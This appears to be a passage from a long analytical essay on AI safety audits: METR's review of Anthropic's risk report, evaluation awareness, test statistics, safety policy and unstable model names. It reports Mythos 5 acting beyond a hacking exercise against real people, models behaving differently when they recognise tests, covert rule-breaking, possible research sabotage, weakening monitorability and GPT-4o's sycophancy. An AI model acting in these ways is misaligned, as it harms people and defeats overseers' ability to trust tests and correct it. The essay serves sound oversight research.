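The groups partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A model with a hidden fault can do little damage if it can't act unnoticed, and good monitoring might stop one that can. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often (evaluation awareness) than it believes.

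### What METR saw

The reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one, so they had to take Anthropic's account of its own tests and monitoring largely on trust. Such a review would reach at best the lowest assurance level on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose.

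Five days before the review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team the employee-like access it had promised in September. METR had engaged the three reviewers before that announcement, and they did not have this access.

The review appeared on 20 October, 67 days after the public report and 97 days after 15 July, the date the report's assessment applies to. The verdict concerns the models Anthropic had in July, so the delay doesn't make it wrong, but a customer who read it in October learned little about any model Anthropic had finished since.

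### Who could change or block the text

Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, mostly to clarify wording but also to improve some of its methodology. The reviewers state that none of their conclusions changed.

A veto is more worrying than a right to redact, because a redacted review at least shows that something is missing, while the public may never hear of a vetoed one. If a company vetoed its most negative reviews and allowed the rest, every published review could be accurate, but together they would still make the company look better than it is. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, and it did allow a review that called its report "far from adequate".

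METR has worked under several other arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve publication of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered all four companies. METR (2026) disclosed that it wrote a September summary of its tests on the model Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. The terms vary, so readers have to check them for each review.

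An earlier METR report, quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), also discloses that some METR staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

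These are good reasons to treat the favourable half of the October verdict with caution, but they hardly weaken the critical half, because reviewers with friends at a company have little motive to exaggerate its failings.

### Agreement because the models were limited

METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of the first group of claims in Anthropic's argument, which says that the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the second and third groups, which cover Anthropic's safeguards and its alignment training.

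An insurer deciding whether to cover Anthropic for the next two years would want to know the main reason for the low risk. If it was strong safeguards, the insurer could ask whether the same safeguards would work on the next model. If it was that the July models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, any substantial gain in capability weakens the case that risk is low, even if Anthropic changes nothing else.

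The reason also explains how METR could agree with the rating and still find the report inadequate for ruling out misalignment. A model might be misaligned but too limited to cause a catastrophe.

### Methods that might miss a higher risk

Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This may be their most serious criticism, because a rating of "low" is weak evidence of safety if the same methods would also have given it to a dangerous model.

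To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an insurer looks at 1,000 models and expects 200 of them to be high-risk. Suppose also that the developers' methods correctly rate 760 of the 800 low-risk models (95%) as "low".

- If the methods catch 90% of the high-risk models, the other 20 also get a "low" rating. Only 20 of the 780 models rated "low" are then dangerous, or about 3%.
- If the methods catch only 20%, 160 dangerous models get a "low" rating. That is 160 out of 920, or about 17%.

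The insurer's initial suspicion of 20% nearly disappears after a "low" rating from the good methods but barely changes after one from the poor methods. METR gave no such figures for Anthropic, so we can't say which case its review is closer to.

METR read Anthropic's account and did no separate investigation for this review, so the insurer should not count Anthropic's rating and METR's agreement as two independent pieces of evidence. METR added an outside judgement of that account, informed by its experience of testing other models.

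### The withheld examples

Some examples that appear in the internal report but not in the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR read them correctly, anyone who relies only on the public report will overestimate the monitoring.

There may be a good reason to withhold such examples, since an account of how an AI agent evaded the monitoring could help someone else do the same. In its October update, Anthropic said that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. But a company also benefits from hiding embarrassing examples, and outsiders can't tell which motive applied here.

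The statement that Anthropic made no redactions refers to METR's review. Anthropic had already left material out of its own report, so METR could publish its full review while part of the evidence METR used stayed secret.

METR at least told readers which conclusion the confidential evidence supported. If it had said only that it had seen confidential material, some readers would probably have found that reassuring. SCVP gives the client less, since the server sends no evidence when a certificate fails.

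Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to these criticisms. Its only documented response is the feedback it gave on METR's draft. The announcement about employee-like access addresses the problem of reviewers who see only a document, but it came out before the review.

### The review as a validation response

The table compares METR's review with the fields of a validation response. METR did not set out to fill in these fields, so a gap does not mean it broke a rule it had accepted.

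| Field | Entry | What the review contains |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Partial | The title names the section under review. The scope statement does not reproduce the instructions METR received. |
| Subject and version | Partial | "Internal Risk Report from August 2026", without a hash or an exact date |
| Time | Present | 20 October for the review and July 2026 for the claim |
| Criteria | Partial | "Confidently ruling out" misalignment is a standard, but the phrase sets no level of confidence. |
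| Status | Partial | A verdict in prose, which does not come from a fixed list of possible results |
| Reasons | Present | Limited capabilities on one side, and doubts about the methods and monitoring on the other |
| Evidence returned | Partial | Readers can consult the public report but not the withheld examples. |
| Signature | Partial | Three named people, whose names alone can't reveal a later change to the text |

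The review's strongest points are how it dates its verdict and the reasons it gives. It dates the verdict separately from the state of affairs the verdict describes, as SCVP does with producedAt and replyValTime. It gives reasons for both its agreement and its criticism, whereas an SCVP server gives reasons only for a rejection and may leave some out.

The subject is harder to identify because METR reviewed a document about models, not the models themselves. Anthropic's argument concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model it calls only "Model 2". The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report refers to two internal models. An outsider cannot tell whether "Model 2" later went on sale under another name.

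METR could easily have identified the internal report more precisely by publishing its hash, which would reveal nothing useful about the 186 pages of text. Anthropic might still object, because the hash would let a journalist prove that a leaked copy was genuine.

### Valid, undetermined or neither

Suppose a hospital keeps a record of the AI models it might buy. The record has a field for the claim "catastrophic risk was low", which can be marked only "valid", "not valid" or "undetermined". "Not valid" would be wrong, since METR thinks the claim is probably true. Either of the other two could be defended.

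The argument for "valid" is that the hospital asked about the risk, and METR's best guess answers that question. No one can prove that a complex system is safe, so a field that required proof would never contain "valid" for any model. Certificate validation doesn't offer proof either, since a thief may have copied Ben's key an hour ago. METR also based its answer on a definite reason, the models' limited capabilities, which doesn't depend on the parts of the argument that METR criticised most.

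However, a server may not ignore a missing revocation list just because most certificates are fine, and an accountant without enough evidence can't give a clean opinion just because the accounts are probably right. By that standard, METR's agreement is an informed opinion, and the hospital should not record it as a pass.

"Undetermined" fits METR's doubts about the methods, because applying methods that might miss a higher risk did not settle the question. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a more general argument that would apply to any auditor. She writes that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control.

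Anthropic's eight claims are more structured than Cotra's description suggests, and METR could say which kind of claim persuaded it. But "somewhat likely to be mitigated" would be hard to falsify, because it is compatible with a catastrophe happening or not happening.

The status "undetermined" leaves out what METR learned, since METR did reach a view and leaned toward one answer. The hospital would record the same status whether a company refused to show its auditor anything or testers suspected a model was dangerous but couldn't prove it.

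Neither word works, because METR answered more than one question. The hospital could instead record each answer separately, as SCVP does with its checks:

| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Was the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low in July 2026? | Probably yes |
| Is the report adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment? | No, far from it |
| Would the report's methods detect a higher risk? | Not confident that they would |
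| Is the monitoring as strong as the public evidence suggests? | Probably not |

The second answer is a negative verdict, not an undetermined one. The status of the first depends on how much confidence the criteria require. If low risk only has to be more likely than not, METR's best guess counts as a pass. If the auditor has to be confident on the basis of methods that would reveal a high risk, the status is "undetermined". The hospital therefore has to choose its standard of proof before it reads the verdict, so that it can't pick whichever standard gives the answer it wants.

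### What short versions lose and long ones leave open

People shorten verdicts whether or not the auditor wants them to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". This is fair for a heading, because it keeps both the agreement and the criticism. But "affirms" is stronger than "best guess", and the heading leaves out METR's reason for thinking the risk is low, so a reader could easily suppose that Anthropic's safeguards had reassured METR.

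Shorter versions are more misleading. A salesperson could truthfully say "METR agrees the risk is low", and a critic could truthfully say "METR found the report far from adequate". A customer who heard only the first statement and one who heard only the second would think they described different reviews.

A prose verdict can also be unclear. "Best guess" could mean 55% or 95%, and an insurer would charge very different premiums for each. "Not confident" might mean that the methods probably fail, or only that nobody has shown they work. We also don't know how far the withheld examples lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring, or whether they came close to changing its conclusion about the overall risk.

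An auditor could close some of these gaps by giving a rough range, such as "we think there is an 80% to 95% chance that the risk was low". The range would look more exact than the evidence behind it, and readers might quote a single number instead of the range. It would still be more useful than "best guess", and if METR gave one in every review, people could eventually compare its estimates with what happened.

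### METR's other reviews of Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's first report of this kind a year earlier. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned models was very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic released it with an internal review and one from METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on evidence that included redacted and unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews. METR's reviewers thus had more evidence in 2025 than in October 2026, when the models were far more capable.

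In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. METR expected the public report to resemble the March version, perhaps with different wording, and promised another review if further changes affected its opinion. The version dates identify what was reviewed better than "August 2026" does. The full text also separates public from non-public evidence, and judges whether the information was adequate separately from whether the analysis was rigorous.

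The closest match to the October verdict came in May, when METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed, but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this" and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including its own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

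"Probably true, but not shown" describes this case exactly. METR judged one piece of evidence too weak, a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people give badly calibrated answers to such questions. METR also said what had persuaded it instead. The description fits the October verdict less well, because the harshest phrase in that verdict is about ruling out misalignment, which is only one step towards the claim that the risk was low.

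METR found another mistake in the survey results, where Anthropic had counted one person's blank answer as a "no". Under RFC 3379, missing information also leads to a negative answer, which is cautious because the client then rejects the certificate. But in a survey about whether a model can do researchers' work, a "no" presumably makes the model look safer, so whether counting missing answers as negative is cautious depends on the question.

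METR reviewed the R&D risk again in November, this time with high access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had now used the same evidence to answer two separate questions, the second of which concerned a criterion that Anthropic had set in advance.

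| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR used | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk very low but not negligible | Drafts, written answers and interviews | Agreed |
| May 2026 | R&D risk very low | The report, non-public material and its own tests | Agreed, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment risk low | The internal report only | Agreed as a best guess, but the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
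| November 2026 | R&D risk low | The private report and extensive other data | Agreed, but the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

In most of these reviews, METR separates the conclusion from the case for it, but the form of its verdicts varies. The reviews differ in their headings, the access METR had, the detail they give about versions, and the company's rights over the text. Comparing the May and October verdicts would not by itself show whether Anthropic's reports had improved, because METR examined different risks with different evidence.

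Better access also came with limits on what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is more precise than the October remark about withheld examples.

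Such redactions can hide how large a figure is. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely below that estimate than above it, though it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was equally consistent with 1.97 and 1.2.

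## AI tests whose result could not be determined

METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and the same doubt applies to most safety tests of AI systems. Seeing a model do something dangerous shows that it can, but if a tester sees no dangerous behavior, the model may be harmless or the test may have been too weak.

### Finding a danger and failing to find one

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A single such run would have proved that the model can behave this way, regardless of the other runs.

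If all 43 runs had been clean, AISI could not have concluded the opposite. There are several possible explanations for a clean result:

- The model can't do the dangerous thing, or never would.
- The testers' prompts or tools were too weak to bring the ability out.
- The testers had too little access, information or time.
- The model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

A model's test result can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. When Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up a piece of software, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the performance of the standard one, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a 427-fold speedup with the experimental scaffold and says that a 300-fold speedup corresponds to about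 40 hours of expert work. The standard scaffold must therefore have produced less than a 214-fold speedup, and a tester who had only that scaffold would have reported that the model fell short of the 300-fold mark.

Limited access can also hide a model's abilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers who use only the commercial version of a model may run into safety filters that obscure what it could do without them. Query limits may also prevent testers from collecting enough results for statistical significance. Access to the model's written reasoning helps testers see whether it refused a task or was unable to do it.

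Testers also need time to design new tests and fix faulty ones. AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to examine an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that wider access takes up a developer's staff time and could leak its secrets, but they think safeguards used in other industries would probably limit these problems. Better access could also benefit developers, because it helps testers avoid overestimating a danger.

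### How much a clean series of tests can prove

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 simulated office tasks and the model sabotages none of them. Let p be the true chance that the model sabotages any given task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of no sabotage in all 100 is (1 − p)^100. When p is 1%, that chance is about 37%, so a clean result would be unsurprising. When p is 3%, it is about 5%.

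By convention, the upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance of happening. For n trials, the tester solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Clean trials | Approximate bound (3/n) | Exact bound | Sabotaged tasks per million at the exact bound |
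|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | About 259,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | About 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% | About 2,990 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.02995% | About 300 |

Even after 1,000 clean trials, the tester can't rule out a sabotage rate of nearly 3,000 tasks in a million. Lowering that bound to one in a million would require about three million clean trials.

The chance that p is below the bound depends partly on how likely sabotage seemed before the test, so the 95% does not mean that this chance is 95%.

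The bound applies only to situations like the ones in the test. If all 100 tasks involved office paperwork, we can infer little from the result about how the model would behave while running a company's computer network. Repeating one task 1,000 times also provides much less evidence than running 1,000 different tasks, because a model that behaves well on a task once will tend to do so every time.

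AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days and found no case in which it sabotaged AI safety research. In its summary for the system card, AISI warned that a model might do so extremely rarely, or only when it was confident of not being caught or encountered some other trigger. More trials would help detect rare sabotage, but they would help with the other two possibilities only if they recreated the right conditions. The summary doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can't calculate for themselves an upper limit on how often the model might sabotage research.

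### Models that recognise a test

Models that recognise an evaluation may change their behaviour, so their test results may not reflect how they behave in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute lists this evaluation awareness as an important limitation of its own work. Running more tests does not solve the problem if the model recognises those tests too.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) provides a recent case. In one test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on AISI's findings by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

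A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act as it would elsewhere, so that figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance". An evaluation-invariant model could recognise every test without making any of the results invalid. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution for Claude, the document that describes how the model should act.

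Anthropic has tried to identify the cases where awareness matters. It used tools that read a model's internal activity and had a judge score each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers don't know how far, or even in which direction, to adjust the other test results.

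Testers can't rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of its interactions with AISI, compared with about 11% for two earlier models, but it was better at recognizing evaluations. When AISI showed the models pairs of conversations and asked which was the evaluation, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, and the earlier models did so 62% and 72% of the time.

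Researchers can estimate the effect of test awareness by changing whether a model believes it is being tested. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a series of research summaries, describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers intervened in the written reasoning of OpenAI's reasoning models and counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Removing the awareness of being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test with a result of 13.2% would have missed almost half of the behaviour.

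Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation and found that the model's reasons for this belief were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These findings are evidence against the defence that the model would never have attacked anyone it believed was real. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

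Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. The improvement would reassure a customer only if training caused it.

### Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6

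Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often included statements that it was being evaluated. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. It therefore decided not to give a formal assessment.

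The system card includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. According to the summary, the tests should not be treated as evidence that the model is aligned or that it is misaligned.

This closely resembles an accountant's disclaimer of opinion, with the reason included. Apollo did say that it had found no egregious misalignment, the kind of reassurance that American auditors must leave out of a disclaimer, but it ended by telling readers not to rely on that finding.

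AISI saw the same problem in the same model but published its findings, with a warning that evaluation awareness complicated them. Both approaches are honest, but AISI's finding is easier to misuse. A salesperson could quote "no instances of research sabotage" and leave out the warning, whereas Apollo's statement contains no favourable verdict to quote.

Anthropic released the model, and had published the system card by 6 February, 13 days after Apollo first received access. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticizes Anthropic for treating Apollo's missing result as a "non-event" when it should have caused alarm. This is partly unfair, since Anthropic gave the result its own heading and had done a great deal of other testing. But the system card doesn't describe anything Anthropic did differently because Apollo could not reach a conclusion.

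### The ASL-3 decision

Anthropic had already taken precautions because it lacked assurance about a model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its safety policy at the time set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached a threshold needed a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the requirement also covered models "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" those thresholds.

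TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that Anthropic applied the protections of its third safety level, ASL-3, to Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed them, because it could not rule out the need. Anthropic had determined that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3.

The protections included software that screened requests and answers for help with such weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic admitted the screening might occasionally interfere with legitimate questions. It also called the decision provisional and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

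When revocation data is missing, a validation server under RFC 3379 reports the certificate as "not valid". Anthropic took the precautions it would have taken if Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it said openly that the question was undecided. An insurer who reads an auditor's disclaimer can likewise treat the question as undecided and take the precautions it would take after a bad result.

The decision is a limited precedent because Anthropic wrote the rule, judged the evidence and chose the response. It also blocked nothing, since customers could use Opus 4 from the day of its release.

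A rule of this kind depends heavily on what counts as "determined". In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for biological and chemical weapons, although it had "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about that conclusion. Restrictions on sensitive information had limited its understanding of who might misuse the model and how. By declaring the question settled, Anthropic avoided the stricter protections that a finding of "not yet determined" would have required.

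Anthropic was more cautious about whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. The model's scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold either, but still wrote the sabotage risk report that its policy required only for models that had.

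In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought the release was correct but that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on for the next major model.

### What replaced the old rule

Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The new policy no longer bases its requirements on safety levels, though Anthropic promises to keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3.

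For each serious risk, the policy now recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that the harm will not happen. For example, a company whose models have extensive access to sensitive systems should make such an argument that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The argument can be simple and rest mostly on the models' limited abilities while the risk is merely plausible, but it needs more support as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

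As written, this is at least as strict about missing evidence as the old rule, because a developer that can't determine whether its model is safe can't make a strong argument that it is. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally. Its firm commitments are narrower and include publishing regular risk reports, like the one METR reviewed in October. A company can describe an unresolved risk in such a report and still release the model.

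Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, concludes that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. It adds that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react.

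The new policy does not prevent Anthropic from holding models back. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong". A test with an undetermined result is a harder case because nothing may look wrong.

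### Blocking or allowing by default

A company, regulator or customer that receives an undetermined result still has to decide what to do. Blocking the model until someone resolves the doubt is the cautious choice, but if doubt is common, it can deny researchers and patients the benefits of many safe models. A strict enough rule would block every model, because no finite number of trials without a failure can bring the upper bound on the failure rate to zero.

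Blocking by default could also put pressure on testers to pass a model. A tester who depends on the developer for access will be reluctant to report "undetermined" if that result stops a release worth a great deal of money.

Allowing the model by default creates a different bad incentive. A company that knows an inconclusive test won't delay its release has little reason to give testers more time or deeper access. It may even prefer a short test, because a short test is less likely to find problems.

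The size of the possible harm also matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that a three-month delay costs a developer $50 million, and that the model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage in that time. The expected damage is $200 million, so the delay is worth its cost. If the damage could only reach $1 billion, the expected damage would be $20 million, and releasing the model would be cheaper.

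When a test result is undetermined, however, there may be nobody who knows whether the chance is 2% or 0.02%. At 0.02%, the expected damage in the $10 billion case falls to $2 million and the answer reverses. The developer is also badly placed to make this calculation, because it pays for the delay while other people suffer most of the damage.

Releasing a model and monitoring it closely is a possible compromise, but its value depends on how well the monitoring works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. Monitoring also can't undo severe harm that happens before anyone reacts.

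Anthropic's argument about competitors is a serious objection to blocking, but it is stronger against a company halting model development altogether than against extra protections for a single release, such as those for Opus 4. Every developer could use it to justify going ahead, so it supports common rules better than it supports allowing models by default. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should ideally decide, for all relevant developers, which safety arguments are adequate.

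An audit report must state why a result could not be determined, because the response should depend on the cause. If the testers ran too few trials, a short delay to run more may settle the question. If the developer refused access, blocking the release gives it a reason to cooperate. If the model recognised the tests, more tests of the same kind won't help, and a block could last until researchers invent better ones.

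Blocking by default makes most sense when the possible harm is catastrophic or irreversible, especially if the developer could have supplied the missing evidence. For smaller risks, extra protections and a deadline for further tests will often be enough. A hospital can be stricter than a regulator, because it loses little by refusing one new model if the one it already uses works well.

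## Whether a finding still refers to the model in service

An auditor may test a model thoroughly and report every doubt, yet the report can still mislead a hospital if the developer has since changed the model.

Certificates don't have this problem. Ben's certificate is a fixed file, so Maria's program can use the file's hash to check whether an answer is about the certificate it holds.

A hosted AI model runs on the provider's computers. A customer sends text to a public name, such as "gpt-4o", and receives an answer. The name covers the model's weights, hidden instructions (the system prompt), filters that block some requests, tools such as web search, and the software and chips that run the service. The provider can change any of these without changing the name.

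### What a name refers to

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe this problem formally. Let I be the set of names and S the set of possible configurations. A resolution is a mapping from one to the other:

r: I → S ∪ {⊥}

Given a name i, r returns the configuration that i refers to, or ⊥ if i refers to none, for example because the developer has retired the model.

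The configuration can also depend on when, where and by whom the name is used. Ristea and Mavroudis call a range of such circumstances a context, C, and write r(i; c) for what the name reaches in one circumstance c. The name is stable over C if it always reaches the same configuration s:

stable(r, i, C) means that r(i; c) = s for every c in C

A model's behavior can change for some users and not for others while its name stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far xAI's model Grok 4 validated ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the website version averaged 33, with scores from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, it averaged 71 and its scores barely varied, though xAI had documented no new version. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times.

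Some names are designed to change what they refer to. In Git, software that programmers use to track versions of their code, a branch name moves to the newest version, while a commit hash always identifies the same content. This becomes a problem when an auditor treats a name that works like a branch as if it were a commit hash.

### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis split the claim "this model is safe", or any similar claim, into two assertions:

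1. The tester examined some configuration, and it passed.
2. People who use the name in context C reach that configuration.

They call the claim bound if stable(r, i, C) holds and r(i) is not ⊥, and unbound otherwise. An unbound claim may still be true of the system the auditor tested, but a hospital can't tell from the name whether it is using that system, so whether the claim is true of today's model is undetermined.

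The definition works only if C includes the auditor's own tests. Suppose an auditor tests an early version in March, and the developer releases a different one in April and never changes it. The name is stable from April onwards, so the definition, read literally, binds a claim about use in that period to a configuration the auditor didn't test. Ristea and Mavroudis clearly don't intend this, since they discuss pre-release audits as a case where users need to know whether the two versions match.

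Their definitions also don't cover a name whose configuration changes only trivially. It isn't stable, because a stable name must always reach the same configuration, and it isn't unstable, because an unstable name must reach "materially different" ones. The definitions also don't specify which changes are material.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and, for the difference between free and paying users, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

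| Date in 2025 | What "GPT-4o" meant in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version |
| 24 to 25 April | The earlier or the new version, as the rollout progressed |
| 25 to 27 April | The new version |
| From late on 27 April | The new version with changed hidden instructions |
| 28 to 29 April | The new or the earlier version. Free users got the earlier one back before paying users did. |
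| After the rollback | The earlier version |

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its pre-release tests had looked good, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy.

Suppose an auditor tested GPT-4o on 22 April and correctly found that it rarely encouraged rash decisions. A clinic that read the report on 26 April would have relied on it for a model that had the same name but was, by OpenAI's own account, "urging impulsive actions".

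After the rollback, the finding probably applied again. A hash of the weights would have shown this, because a restored file has its old hash, but SCVP's configuration number would not, because the server never reuses a number. An audit record could use the hash to identify the version and the number to identify the period. But the hash would cover only the weights, and OpenAI didn't say in its account whether the changed instructions stayed in place.

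This incident concerned ChatGPT. API users can choose a dated version, or snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is supposed to stay the same.

### A test of OpenAI's system_fingerprint

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether OpenAI's own metadata could show that a model name still led to the same configuration. The API returned a code called system_fingerprint with each answer. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the code as identifying the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings that produced the answer. The code also changes if the customer changes the request, and OpenAI expected its own infrastructure updates to change it "a few times a year".

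From 11 March to 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent batches of 100 identical requests to each of six model names. They used one account and one location, fixed the seed (a number that controls random choices), and set the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick the most likely next word. Any variation in the code therefore came from OpenAI's side.

They collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each name. To judge stability, they counted the different codes each name returned and calculated the share of the most common one. A perfectly stable name would have returned the same code every time.

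| Model name, steadiest first | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

No model name was close to stable, not even one that included a date. The steadiest snapshot returned 37 codes in two months.

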